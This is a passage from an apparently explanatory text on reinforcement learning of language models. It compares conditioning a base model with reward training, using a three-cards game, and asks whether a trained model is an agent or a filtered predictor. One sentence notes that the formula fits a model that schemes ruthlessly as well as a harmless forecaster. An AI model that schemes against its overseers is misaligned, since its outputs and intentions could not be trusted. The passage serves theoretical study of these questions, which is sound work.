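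In practice, training may not reach the target, because a real network usually cannot represent it exactly. Dymetman compares two imperfect versions. The first keeps nearly the right proportions but fails 7% of the time. The second fails only 2% of the time but produces text 3 in 88% of cases. When the penalty is weak, the second scores better in training, although it is much further from the conditioned base model.

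Some developers also leave out the penalty, as Dong and colleagues did in reinforcement pre-training. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that without the penalty, a model's outputs keep getting less varied. Hubinger and colleagues note that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, which also keeps a model near its starting point. They doubt that the mathematical result covers early stopping, but they consider such results only suggestive about real training.

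Conditioning and reward training also give different results when success depends partly on luck. In the three-cards game, conditioning random players' games on a win gave three diamonds, the only sure way to win, a probability of 1/3, because many winners had opened with a heart and been lucky. But if r is the average reward of each sequence and β is 0.1, the formula gives three diamonds a probability of 0.97, because reward training favours what reliably works over what successful players usually did. The two methods can agree, as they do in the table, when the check for success depends only on the text. An agent that trades shares or sends ferries to sea is more like the card player, because its success depends partly on luck.

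Even where the formula holds exactly, it cannot show that the trained model merely predicts, because it can yield any model p that gives every text some probability. Setting the reward to r(x) = β log(p(x)/p₀(x)) turns the base model into p. The formula can therefore fit the outputs of a model that schemes ruthlessly as well as those of one that only makes harmless forecasts.

An operator can also produce the last row of the table without any training by sampling from the base model and discarding every text that fails the check. This takes two attempts on average. A perfectly trained model would write the same texts with the same frequencies, but only its weights would have changed in response to which texts passed. On Butlin's view, that difference could make the trained model an agent and leave the base model a predictor with a filter attached. Someone who judges only by present behaviour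 would have to treat the trained model and the filtered system alike, even though the check, rather than the network, selects the texts in the filtered system.
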